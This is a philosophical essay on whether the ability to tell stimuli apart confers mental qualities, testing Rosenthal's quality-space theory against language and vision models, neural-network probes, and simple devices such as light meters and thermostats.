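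Cosine similarity is arguably not the user's choice if the model's training relied on it. *Hues and Cues* (2025) describes CLIP, a widely used model that embeds both pictures and text, as trained to calculate similarities between the two. This is a good reason to compare CLIP's vectors by cosine, but the training did not also supply a threshold. The researchers compared 480 flat colours with 34 words and kept the five closest colours for each word, a cutoff that does not come from CLIP. A rule that always keeps the closest colours gives an answer even when the vectors contain little information about the word. In *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026), models got broad colour categories right but missed the finer agreement among people, and some defaulted to the same blue square for words such as "apple", "axolotl" and "toad".

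The user has more freedom if she can multiply the vectors by a table of weights before comparing them. The vectors for three inputs, with hundreds of numbers each, are almost always linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. She can therefore choose weights that turn them into any three vectors she likes, including three that make red match yellow and leave orange on its own. A program that used those weights would really have this odd matching relation, but its structure would come from her choice of weights. With vectors of 1,000 numbers, she can find any relation she wants among as many as 1,000 inputs in the same way.

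### Colour codes and colours

A text-only language model receives words or codes, never colours, so its ability to tell two colour codes apart is no evidence that it can tell the colours apart. Web designers write colours as hex codes, in which three pairs of characters give the amounts of red, green and blue, so pure red is #FF0000. Changing this to #FE0000 lowers the red by one step out of 255. Hardly anyone could see the difference, but a model can respond differently to the two codes because they are different strings. It can also respond differently to "#FF0000" and "pure red", which stand for the same colour.

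Researchers have instead asked language models how similar the colours are. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, gave three OpenAI models descriptions of two stimuli and asked for a similarity rating. Each prompt also contained three human ratings as examples. The researchers averaged ten ratings per pair and calculated how well the averages correlated with human data:

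| Stimuli | Correlation | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

Ratings from two halves of the human raters correlated at 0.90 for pitch and 0.46 for consonants, so GPT-4 did about as well as people on both. In the models' ratings, as in human hearing, two notes an octave apart are more alike than some notes that are closer in pitch. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on pictures as well as text, but GPT-4's advantage over the other two models was no larger for colour than for pitch or taste. Marjieh and colleagues attribute the improvement to richer training on text.

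The loudness result shows how far these ratings are from discrimination. The human data came from people who heard eight tones between 71.1 and 74.6 decibels and confused some of them with others. The researchers converted the confusions into similarities with the formula

*s*ₓᵧ = √(*p*ₓᵧ *p*ᵧₓ / (*p*ₓₓ *p*ᵧᵧ))

where *p*ₓᵧ is the proportion of trials on which people took tone *x* for tone *y*. If they identify each of two tones correctly 60% of the time and take it for the other 30% of the time, the similarity is 0.5. The models had no tones to confuse. They received descriptions of the tones and produced numbers, and a program that subtracted one decibel value from the other would probably correlate well with the human data too.

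A correlation can also be high when two sets of ratings agree only about broad groups of colours. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, used a stricter comparison. They had similarity ratings of 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red–green colour blindness, and they asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the same colours from their hex codes. A computer then paired the colours in one set of ratings with those in another without knowing which was which. It looked for the pairing weights Γ that made this sum as small as possible:

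Σ (*D*ᵢⱼ − *D*′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

*D*ᵢⱼ is the dissimilarity of colours *i* and *j* in one set, *D*′ₖₗ is the dissimilarity of *k* and *l* in the other, and Γᵢₖ is the weight for pairing *i* with *k*. The sum is small if colours that are far apart in one set are paired with colours that are equally far apart in the other.

| Compared with people with typical vision | Correlation | Colours paired correctly |
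|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| Standard colour-difference formula | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| Distance between red, green and blue values | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red–green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

Random pairing would get about 1% of the colours right. The score counts pairing a colour with its closest neighbour as a complete miss, so the low figures make the structures look more different than they are. The computer identified 85 of the 93 colours in GPT-4's ratings by their positions alone, which is how quality-space theory identifies qualities.

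By this measure, GPT-4's structure matched that of people with typical vision much more closely than colour-blind people's did. Yet colour-blind people can tell many colours apart by looking, whereas GPT-4 received no colours in this test. The structural claim about GPT-4 is not trivial, because GPT-3.5 and both colour formulas failed the same test. It also does not depend on a relation that the researchers made up, because the model produced the ratings and would have rated other codes too. But the claim is only about how the model rates codes, and Kawakita and colleagues say it remains unclear whether GPT-4's internal representations of colour are similar to ours.

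A rating of "very similar" also means something different for a language model than for a person. As two reds become more similar, a person eventually cannot tell them apart. A model can rate #FF0000 and #FE0000 as almost identical and still correctly report that their third characters differ. Its similarity scale therefore does not end at the point where it can no longer tell two colors apart, so we cannot construct the scale from what the model fails to tell apart, the way Rosenthal constructs a person's quality space.

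The ratings are better understood as predictions of what people would say. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4 sorted the same hex codes into different categories when asked in Russian, partly reproducing the Russian division of blue into *siniy* and *goluboy*. They also cite research suggesting that people blind from birth can learn a great deal about colours through language. Such a person could learn that orange is more like red than like green, and rate colour words well, without being able to tell an orange chip from a green one. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) asked GPT models how strongly words relate to each sense. The models' ratings resembled people's but differed from them more than people's ratings differed from one another.

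### Asking models about pictures

Many models now take pictures as well as text. An image encoder, a network much like the classifiers described earlier, turns the picture into vectors, which a language model receives together with a question. The stimulus can then be an actual colour, and the answer is the system's own response. When Kawakita and colleagues gave GPT-4 colour patches instead of codes, the computer paired slightly fewer colours correctly. Ehab and colleagues report that other researchers compared 16 networks with human similarity judgements of 93 colours and found a fine-grained match only for CLIP models.

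These experiments still concern similarity judgements. Likewise, *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (2026) compared models' assessments of contrast with a scale derived from human responses. The correlations ranged from 0.14 for Intern to 0.86 for Qwen, but each came from only seven data points, so GPT's 0.75 was not statistically significant.

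*Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* tested discrimination directly and found that people could detect smaller changes than any of its models could. But its results also depended on how the models answered. In a preliminary test, the models were asked whether two pictures differed noticeably in contrast. Several small models never or almost never answered yes. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered yes about 89% of the time, and 75% of the time for differences near the limit of human vision. It might detect tiny differences, or it might answer yes to almost anything. To find out, we would need to know how often it answers yes to two identical pictures, which is the false-alarm rate F in the formula for d′. The main test suggests a bias towards yes, because when several consistent answers in a row were required, the model's contrast threshold rose to level 36 on a scale of 50, compared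 with 3.4 for humans.

The measured thresholds also depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers named the kind of distortion, the thresholds of four models fell by an average of 38% for blur and 68% for banding (visible steps in what should be a smooth gradient). Several other models gave incomplete or otherwise invalid answers more than 80% of the time, which raised their measured thresholds. The thresholds in *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* therefore reflect both what each model could detect and how well it could answer a particular question.

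Rosenthal can treat different questions as he treats different responses from an animal, so success with any one question is enough to show discrimination. But the pictures must cause the difference in answers, and some answers seem to come from memory. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) altered well-known visual illusions and found that many models gave the same answer even when the visual evidence had changed.

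### Probes and random labels

Researchers can avoid relying on the model's answers by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of an input from a network's internal vectors. For example, a probe might use the vector for a word to predict whether the word is a noun. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the vectors contain information about the property. But the probe has its own adjustable weights, and we have seen that the right weights can impose any arrangement on a limited number of vectors.

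Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. They trained probes to label words with one of 45 parts of speech, using vectors from a language model called ELMo. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags. Because the random tags have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can learn them only by memorising which tag goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as

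selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (weighted sums only) | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network did slightly better on the real tags, but it learned the random ones almost as well. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo's vectors are organised by part of speech. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

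This is a practical version of Newman's objection. If a probe could learn every random labelling perfectly, its success would show only that different words have different vectors, and therefore how many words there are. We can run the same check on tones. If a probe can learn the order 0, 3, 6, 2, 5, 1, 4 from a model's vectors as easily as the order 0 to 6, its success with the usual order does not show that the vectors have that order. If the usual order is much easier to learn, especially from few examples, that is some evidence that the vectors already have it.

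The test has problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best solution to a control task is memorisation, whereas real grammar depends on context. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. Accuracy on the two tasks may therefore differ for reasons other than how the vectors are organised. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests had indicated the opposite. The paper questions whether random tags isolate what the probe learns by itself.

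Researchers still use control tasks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying networks' internal workings, presents them as a baseline for probes. Some researchers now design the control to rule out a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would help it answer directly. Earlier states helped more often, so a probe could do well by working out a state's position alone. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and probes trained on the true labels still did better, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) retrained each of its probes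 1,000 times on shuffled answers. It also warns that a poor result may mean only that the probe failed to recover the information.

Even a highly selective probe does not show that a system discriminates anything. For example, a linear probe can learn to separate light greys from dark ones using the numbers in a picture file, but it cannot learn random labels for all 256 shades. The probe is therefore selective, although the file does not tell greys apart. A control task with random labels can show that an arrangement is in the vectors and not just in the probe. To show that the system uses the arrangement, a researcher has to change the vectors and see whether the system's answers change.

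### Information that the answers do not use

In vision language models, probes often find visual information that the models' answers don't reflect. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) reported that models failed at simple tasks such as judging whether two circles overlap, although linear probes showed that their encoders had enough information to solve them. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared whole models with direct readouts of their encoders on tasks such as judging depth and finding the same point in two pictures. The whole models did much worse, often near chance. The visual information remained available throughout the model, so Fu and colleagues concluded that the language model was failing to use it. However, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, weakened the visual vectors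 and found that the language model could largely compensate.

*VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models do badly when they have no name for what they see. The researchers marked a shape in one picture and asked models to find it among four shapes in another. With irregular squiggles, Qwen3-VL-2B answered correctly 29.0% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Comparing its internal vectors for the marked shapes gave the right answer 74.2% of the time. With familiar shapes such as stars and circles, the model got 54.1% right when it answered directly and 97.3% when it reasoned in words first. Teaching models arbitrary names for squiggles also improved their answers. If a model matches two stars because it labels both "star", it is using something like a concept, which Berger and Rosenthal distinguish from a mental quality.

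*Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) disputes part of this explanation. The right option in the squiggle task is an exact copy of the marked shape, so a readout that compares the two regions can succeed just because their pixels are identical. For the larger Qwen3-VL-8B, such a readout scored 100%, but it was given the marked locations, which the model has to find for itself. Zhang therefore trained a fairer probe on the internal state from which the model produces its answer. This probe scored 64%, while the model answered 41% correctly. The gap between probe and answer was almost the same for squiggles and nameable shapes, so names helped the model but don't explain the gap.

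Zhang then tested whether the model used the same part of its internal state as the probe. Removing that part, or making it two or four times stronger, changed the model's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, so the difference that let the probe distinguish the right shape from the wrong ones hardly affected the model's answers. The model may still be able to make the distinction in another way. The same edits had equally little effect when models matched points in photographs, a task on which Qwen3-VL-8B scored 77%, so it must have reached those answers some other way.

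A counting experiment gives a clearer example of information that affects the answer only at a late stage. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, used pairs of pictures such as a normal ostrich and one edited to have three legs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of 197 normal pictures but in only six of the edited ones. For 131 of the 138 normal pictures it got right, it gave the same answer for the edited version. But when it gave the familiar number for an edited picture, a probe on an earlier layer favoured the correct number about half the time. The researchers then replaced internal states from the normal picture with states from the edited one. This had little effect in the middle layers, but in the last layers it moved the model's scores towards the new number.

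Judged by its answers, then, the model usually fails to tell a two-legged ostrich from a three-legged one, even when a probe can. If a quality-space theorist counted every difference that a probe could find, the researcher's readout would determine the model's qualities. If she counted only the answers to one question, she might miss discriminations that another question would reveal. The replacement experiment offers a middle course, where she counts an internal difference if it changes some response of the model, including, here, changes in its scores that are too small to change the answer.

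Further training complicates this, as it does with animals. Zhang adjusted only the parts of two models that compare one picture with the other, about 0.02% of their weights, and their accuracy at matching points on different objects of the same kind rose by 25 to 28 percentage points. Before this training, the models' visual vectors already contained information about the matches, but the models compared the points only weakly, and the result did not reach the state from which they produced their answers. The training therefore supplied a comparison that the models had largely lacked, rather than only revealing an ability they already had. Under Rosenthal's rule of testing one individual at one time, the improved discriminations belong only to the trained models.

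## Whether telling apart is enough for having qualities

The reply to the triviality objection shows that a system's matching relation depends on the system and not on a theorist's choice. It does not show that the system has mental qualities. Two claims are easy to confuse here:

- The individuating claim: if a system has mental qualities, what it can tell apart determines which ones they are.
- The conferring claim: if a system can tell stimuli apart, it has mental qualities.

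In *Quality space computations for consciousness*, Fleming and Shea define structuralism as the view that an experience's relations to other experiences make it an experience of a specific type. On this definition, a structuralist can explain why a state is an experience of red and not of green without explaining why it is an experience at all.

The reply supports only the individuating claim. A machine that sorts coins by diameter also has a matching relation. An engineer can find out which coins it confuses, and nobody can change the result by writing a different list of pairs. So if the reply proved that a listener has qualities, it would prove that the coin sorter has them too. The reply applies to qualities only through the rule that two qualities are neighbours when the stimuli that usually elicit them match. This rule arranges the qualities that a perceiver has, and if coins elicit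 no qualities in the machine, there are none to arrange.

### Where qualities enter Rosenthal's argument

Rosenthal needs a further premise to reach the conferring claim, and he seems to have one in his view that perceptual detection and discrimination would be "altogether impossible without mental qualities". Berger and Rosenthal add that all perceiving consists in distinguishing one property, object or event from others. Like Young and colleagues, they argue that distinguishing things requires different mental states, which differ in their mental qualities.

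A coin sorter also needs different states to tell coins apart, such as different lever heights. But the argument gives no reason to call a lever's height a mental state. If "discriminate" means only to respond differently at a rate above chance, the coin sorter discriminates, so the premise is false unless the lever's heights are mental. If it means to discriminate perceptually, the premise is plausible, but we can't apply it until we know the system perceives.

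Rosenthal says that people making perceptual decisions "function somewhat like measuring devices," but only to contrast these decisions with introspective ones, which require extra psychological processing. People can resemble measuring devices in this respect without the devices having everything that people have, so the remark does not settle which meaning he needs. It does suggest that his method would work on a device. An engineer could find the just noticeable differences (JNDs) of a light meter by following every step Rosenthal's experimenter takes before the last, which is to infer a space of qualities.

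Two of his arguments bear on that last step. Some critics explain unconscious discrimination by subpersonal processing (brain activity that is not itself mental). He replies that such processing would then explain conscious discrimination too, which would leave qualities with no explanatory role. He also argues from continuity. From the experiments Raffman reports, he concludes that conscious qualities can have unconscious aspects, so he finds it natural to explain wholly unconscious discrimination by wholly unconscious qualities.

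Both arguments start from someone who consciously sees colours on some occasions and discriminates without awareness on others. The coin sorter has no conscious perception to start from, and we can explain its sorting by its levers without implying that anyone's qualities explain nothing. The first argument is also doubtful for people, because brain processes and qualities can both explain the same behaviour. Similarly, a diamond's hardness and the arrangement of its atoms both explain why it scratches glass.

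A critic could object to Rosenthal that if the coin sorter's levers can discriminate without qualities, perhaps we can too. He could reply that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, but it does not follow that birds do. This is a good answer about people, but in giving it he would give up the claim that all discrimination requires qualities.

His proposed test for conscious perception in animals also assumes that the subject perceives. Chimpanzees and pigeons, like people, sometimes miss a change in what they are looking at (change blindness). If an independent test showed that an animal had still registered a change it missed, he thinks the best explanation would be that it perceived the change unconsciously. This would show that the animal's species perceives consciously as well. But the vision model that counted two legs on a three-legged ostrich could give a similar result, since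 a probe sometimes found the correct number in its internal states. This is evidence that the model consciously saw the rest of the bird only if we already have reason to think it sees.

### A light meter, litmus paper and a barcode reader

Some very simple devices meet the discrimination condition on similarity. Suppose a circuit counts the electrons that a photodiode releases when a flash of light falls on it, stores the number, does the same for a second flash and indicates which was brighter. The count varies between identical flashes because light arrives at random, and its standard deviation is about the square root of the average. If one flash releases 10,000 electrons on average and another 10,100, the standard deviation is about 100, so d′ is about 1 and the circuit is right on 76% of trials.

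Taking that as one JND, the number of JNDs between flashes with averages *a* and *b* is roughly

N(*a*, *b*) = 2(√*b* − √*a*)

This gives 200 JNDs from 10,000 to 40,000 electrons and another 200 from 40,000 to 90,000. By Rosenthal's measure, the middle flash is equally similar to the other two. The matches overlap as they did for the seven tones and extend to flashes that nobody has presented. Both the noise and the readout belong to the device.

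Rosenthal has one reason of his own to deny that this light meter has a quality for every flash it can discriminate. As with the row of tones, we can reverse the row of flashes without changing any matches, so on his view of symmetry the dimmest and brightest flashes would share a quality, although the meter tells them apart. But an engineer can easily remove the symmetry. For example, a meter could register 200 steps of red light when there is no green, 100 steps of green when there is no red, and proportionally fewer steps of each as the other increases. Its space would be a lopsided triangle, so no reversal would map it onto itself.

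Litmus paper turns red in acid, blue in alkali, and shades of purple in between, but no part of the paper responds to these colours. A chemist looks at two strips and decides whether they match, just as the user of an embedding model decides how close two vectors must be to count as matching. The paper alone therefore has no matching relation unless we count its colour as a response, and then we still have to choose how different two shades must be to count as distinct.

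A barcode reader has the opposite problem. It tells products apart perfectly and responds to each one's code, for example by displaying a price, but its responses do not order the products, so soup is no closer to soap than to batteries. Its mistakes do not order them either. Many grocery codes have thirteen digits, and the last is a check digit. The reader multiplies the digits alternately by 1 and 3, adds up the results, and rejects the code unless the total is a multiple of 10. Misreading one digit by *d* changes the total by *d* or 3*d*, and neither is a multiple of 10 when *d* is between 1 and 9. A single misread digit therefore produces an error message and never the price of another product.

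An image classifier fails in the same way if it only outputs labels, but it meets the condition if it is part of a system that uses the gradations in its vectors. The condition therefore excludes some systems because they lack a readout or a similarity order. It does not exclude the light meter, which has both, even though there is no obvious reason to think a light meter has a mind.

### Accepting qualities in simple devices

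A quality-space theorist could accept that the light meter has qualities. Since the meter has no thoughts about its own states, Rosenthal's theory of consciousness implies that its qualities would all be unconscious and it would have no experiences. This makes the claim that it has qualities much less strange than it sounds.

It is hard to say what the light meter's qualities would explain. Rosenthal uses people's qualities to explain how things consciously appear to them, as well as how they tell things apart. Nothing appears to the meter, so saying that one of its states has a quality adds nothing to saying that the state lets it tell one flash from its neighbours. The claim that telling apart confers qualities is then true by definition, and anyone who denies that the meter has them is disagreeing about the meaning of the word "mental".

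Qualities may also be unnecessary for experience. Berger and Brown, in *Rosenthal's Representationalism*, take Rosenthal to hold that a suitable thought about being in a state is sufficient for an experience, even if the person is not in that state. So a person could have the experience of seeing red while in no state with the quality red. If they are right, a quality is neither sufficient nor necessary for an experience, and finding that a device has qualities in this thin sense would be no evidence about whether it has experiences.

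### Requiring a system to use its similarities

Theorists who deny that light meters have qualities need a requirement beyond telling things apart. They could require that a system use the similarities among its states, not merely have them. Philosophers have discussed this requirement in a debate about internal models, such as maps in the brain, which represent things by sharing their structure. That debate is about representation, but a quality-space theorist could adopt the requirement too.

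Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, argues that requiring a representation to have a structure that corresponds to something outside it excludes very little. He is responding to the philosopher William Ramsey, who counts internal models as genuine representations but regards detectors, such as the metal strip in a thermostat, as mere links in a causal chain. Morgan replies that the strip also has such a structure, because its shapes stand in the same order as the temperatures that cause them, and the thermostat uses this correspondence to control the heating. Even an oil warning light has such a correspondence, with only two states. According to Morgan, the light is as much a measuring instrument as a fuel gauge but makes fewer distinctions.

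In *Structural representations*, Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski answer Morgan that a system uses a similarity if changing the degree of similarity would change how well the system succeeds. Their main example is the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain where cells that tend to fire together correspond to places that are close together. Suppose an experimenter distorts this pattern while the rat is in a maze it has learned. If the rat relies on the pattern's similarity to the maze, it should become worse at finding food, roughly in proportion to the distortion. They argue that the rat's success depends on the relation between pattern and maze, even though the experimenter changes only the pattern, because the same change could help the rat in a different maze.

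They argue that similarity makes no difference in a thermostat. Suppose we alter the strip so that its shape at 33 °C is closer to its old shape at 17 °C than to its shape at 34 °C. The order of the shapes no longer matches the order of the temperatures, but the thermostat still works as long as each shape switches the heating on or off correctly.

This is true only if the strip always takes exactly the right shape. Suppose vibration sometimes bends it a little. Before the alteration, a strip at 33 °C might take the shape for 34 °C, which would not affect the heating. Afterwards, it might take the shape for 17 °C, and the heating would come on in a hot room. Paßler and Doerig, following Shea, describe the general advantage of ordered signals. Paul Revere's lanterns used an arbitrary code, one if the British came by land and two if by sea. If a lantern's brightness had signalled the size of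 the army, a slight error in brightness would have caused only a slight error about the army's size. So the similarities among a thermostat's states do contribute to its success when there is noise, by Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's own test.

The light meter passes the same test even without noise. If we swapped its stored counts for a dim and a medium flash, it would report the wrong flash as brighter. Requiring a system to use its similarities therefore excludes the barcode reader but not the light meter. We could reshuffle the barcode reader's codes however we liked, as long as we updated the price list to match.

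Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's second mark of internal models is that the system itself partly controls how its states change. They compare someone who crosses a city by reacting to familiar landmarks with someone who follows satellite navigation. The navigation system works out what comes next, so it can also plan a journey that nobody is making. The light meter fails this test because it only reacts. But this seems the wrong test for qualities. A person who says which of two tomatoes is redder is also reacting to what is in front of her, and she does not have to plan or imagine anything to see their colours.

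The requirement would not exclude everything without a mind either. Morgan points out that plants have circadian clocks, which are chemical mechanisms with a cycle of about 24 hours. Daylight keeps the clock in step with the day, but the clock produces the cycle itself. The plant does better when its activities fit the time of day, so it uses the correspondence, and the clock seems to have the second mark as well. The requirement does exclude some clocks, such as the 47-hour clock of a Somalian cavefish that evolved in darkness, which corresponds to nothing outside the fish. Morgan reports that Ramsey accepted in correspondence that plant clocks might be structural representations. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski could accept this too, because they regard their criteria as minimal and expect internal models to range from very simple to very sophisticated. If they do, a system can meet their criteria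 without having a mind.

A quality-space theorist could object that keeping time is not sensing anything. That is plausible, but the requirement is then sensing, and using a similarity does not explain what sensing is. Paßler and Doerig avoid this problem because they assume that people have experiences with a certain structure and look for the brain activity that determines the content of those experiences. Their criteria help with the individuating claim and need not identify which systems have experiences.

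### Similarity that the system itself registers

A stronger requirement is that some part of the system register how its states are related. Fleming and Shea illustrate the difference with a thermometer and a phone's map. Each level of mercury in a thermometer has a place among the other levels, but a single reading does not represent the others. The blue dot on the map, by contrast, shows where the user is in relation to everything else on the screen.

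Some theories of consciousness hold that the quality of an experience depends partly on its similarities to other experiences. Fleming and Shea discuss the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau's account, in which a monitoring mechanism determines whether sensory signals come from the outside world. The mechanism has an index for each sensory state, and similarities among the indices give it implicit knowledge of the whole sensory space. On Lau's view, experiencing red includes experiencing how it resembles other colours, so a creature that could only ever experience one flash of light would not experience it as having any particular colour.

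If having qualities required such a mechanism, the thermostat and light meter would have none. The light meter compares two flashes, but it keeps no record of how either relates to all the others. But a programmer could easily supply the mechanism by writing a program that stores a table of the similarities among a million colours and looks up a colour's place whenever a camera detects it. Lau's theory also requires the mechanism to judge what is real, but that condition has nothing to do with similarity.

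The requirement also conflicts with Rosenthal's separation of quality from consciousness. Fleming and Shea explain that, on theories like Lau's, similarities among sensory states contribute to experience only if the monitoring mechanism reproduces them, although those it does not reproduce may still affect behaviour. Rosenthal would attribute these similarities to unconscious qualities. A theorist who used the requirement to exclude the light meter would therefore have to deny that people have unconscious qualities, or at least any that the mechanism does not register. Rosenthal would also have reason to reject the requirement because, according to Fleming and Shea, his theory allows relations between qualities that occur together to affect experience, but not relations to the rest of the space.

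Fleming and Shea suggest how to test whether the whole space matters. An experimenter would change other parts of a perceiver's neural activation space, then recreate the same local pattern of activity. If the whole space helps to determine the experience, the experience should be different. As related evidence, they cite an experiment in which training strengthened the connections between two points in visual space and also changed the perceived distance between untrained points. Such experiments could show what determines the character of an experience, but only in creatures that we already believe have experiences.

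### Smooth and sparse coding

One sign of consciousness based on the same theory, smooth and sparse coding that generates a quality space, is easier to look for in a machine. A code is smooth if similar stimuli produce similar internal states, and sparse if each stimulus activates only a small proportion of the units. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 report by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, lists such coding as one of fourteen indicators of consciousness, but does not treat any single indicator as proof.

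Image classifiers partly meet this description. Many of their layers replace negative values with zero, so about half the units in a layer with random weights are inactive for a given picture. That is not very sparse, but a programmer can increase the number of zeros by penalising activity during training. Smoothness is less certain. A small enough change to a picture always causes a small change in the vector, but each layer may enlarge the difference. If each of five layers triples it, the final difference is 3⁵, or 243, times as large as the original. Barely visible alterations can change a classifier's label, which suggests that differences do grow this way in some directions.

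Smooth and sparse coding does not require anything like a mind. A row of ten light sensors could do it, with each responding to a narrow band of wavelengths that overlaps its neighbours' bands. Any pure colour would activate one or two sensors, and a slight change of wavelength would shift the activity only slightly. It is hard to see why ten such sensors would have qualities if one does not.

Sparseness also has little to do with discrimination. Suppose a system's noise is equal in every direction. If we rotate all its vectors together, every distance stays the same, so an ideal readout could tell apart exactly the same stimuli as before. But the rotated vectors will usually have very few zeros, so the code will usually no longer be sparse. If discrimination determines which qualities a system has, the two codes give it the same qualities. A theorist who thought only the sparse code gave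 the system qualities would need a reason from outside the discrimination account.

### Perception and flexible use

The last candidate is that the system must perceive. The philosopher Tyler Burge distinguishes perception from the mere registration of sensory information, which already happens in the retina. Berger and Rosenthal consider the objection that mental qualities cannot be accurate or inaccurate and so belong with the retina's states. They reply that a mental quality of red is accurate if and only if it results from a corresponding instance of perceptible red. But the possibility of error does not separate perceivers from light meters. A light meter can be inaccurate in much the same way, since a warm photodiode releases some electrons even in darkness.

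Human errors can involve more of the mind than this. Rosenthal mentions that a grey banana can elicit a yellow quality, which psychologists attribute to memory of the usual colour. Berger and Rosenthal also hold that qualities interact with concepts, as when someone sees a brown shape as a dog. This suggests a requirement of flexible use, by which a state has a quality only if the system can use that state for many purposes.

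A better requirement is that the system can learn new uses for the state. Having many uses is not enough, because circadian clocks regulate a range of processes and behaviours. A pigeon that has learned to peck at red and not at green could have learned the reverse, or to peck at red only after hearing a tone. The light meter can only indicate which flash is brighter unless someone rewires it.

Flexible use is less arbitrary than the other requirements because Rosenthal's method for animals already depends on it. An animal can take his test only if it can learn to respond to a difference that previously meant nothing to it. But he also accepts priming as evidence of a quality, and a person primed by a hidden colour may be unable to use it in any new way. A theorist could answer that the requirement applies to types of state. People can use conscious sensings of red flexibly, so an unconscious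 sensing of red belongs to a type that meets the requirement.

Appealing to a capacity to learn new uses does not conflict with Rosenthal's rule of testing an individual at one time. The rule concerns which qualities the individual has, and it excludes discriminations that the individual could make only after practice. A pigeon that has not yet learned to distinguish two reds does not have a separate quality for each, but its ability to learn may be part of what makes it a perceiver.

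Requiring flexible use would exclude light meters, barcode readers and plant clocks, and perhaps animals whose responses are all fixed. It would not clearly exclude vision language models. The same internal states can help such a model answer questions about colour, shape or number, and further training can give those states new uses. But these models often fail to use visual information that a probe can find in their internal states. Flexible use comes in degrees, and the discrimination account does not specify how much a system needs.
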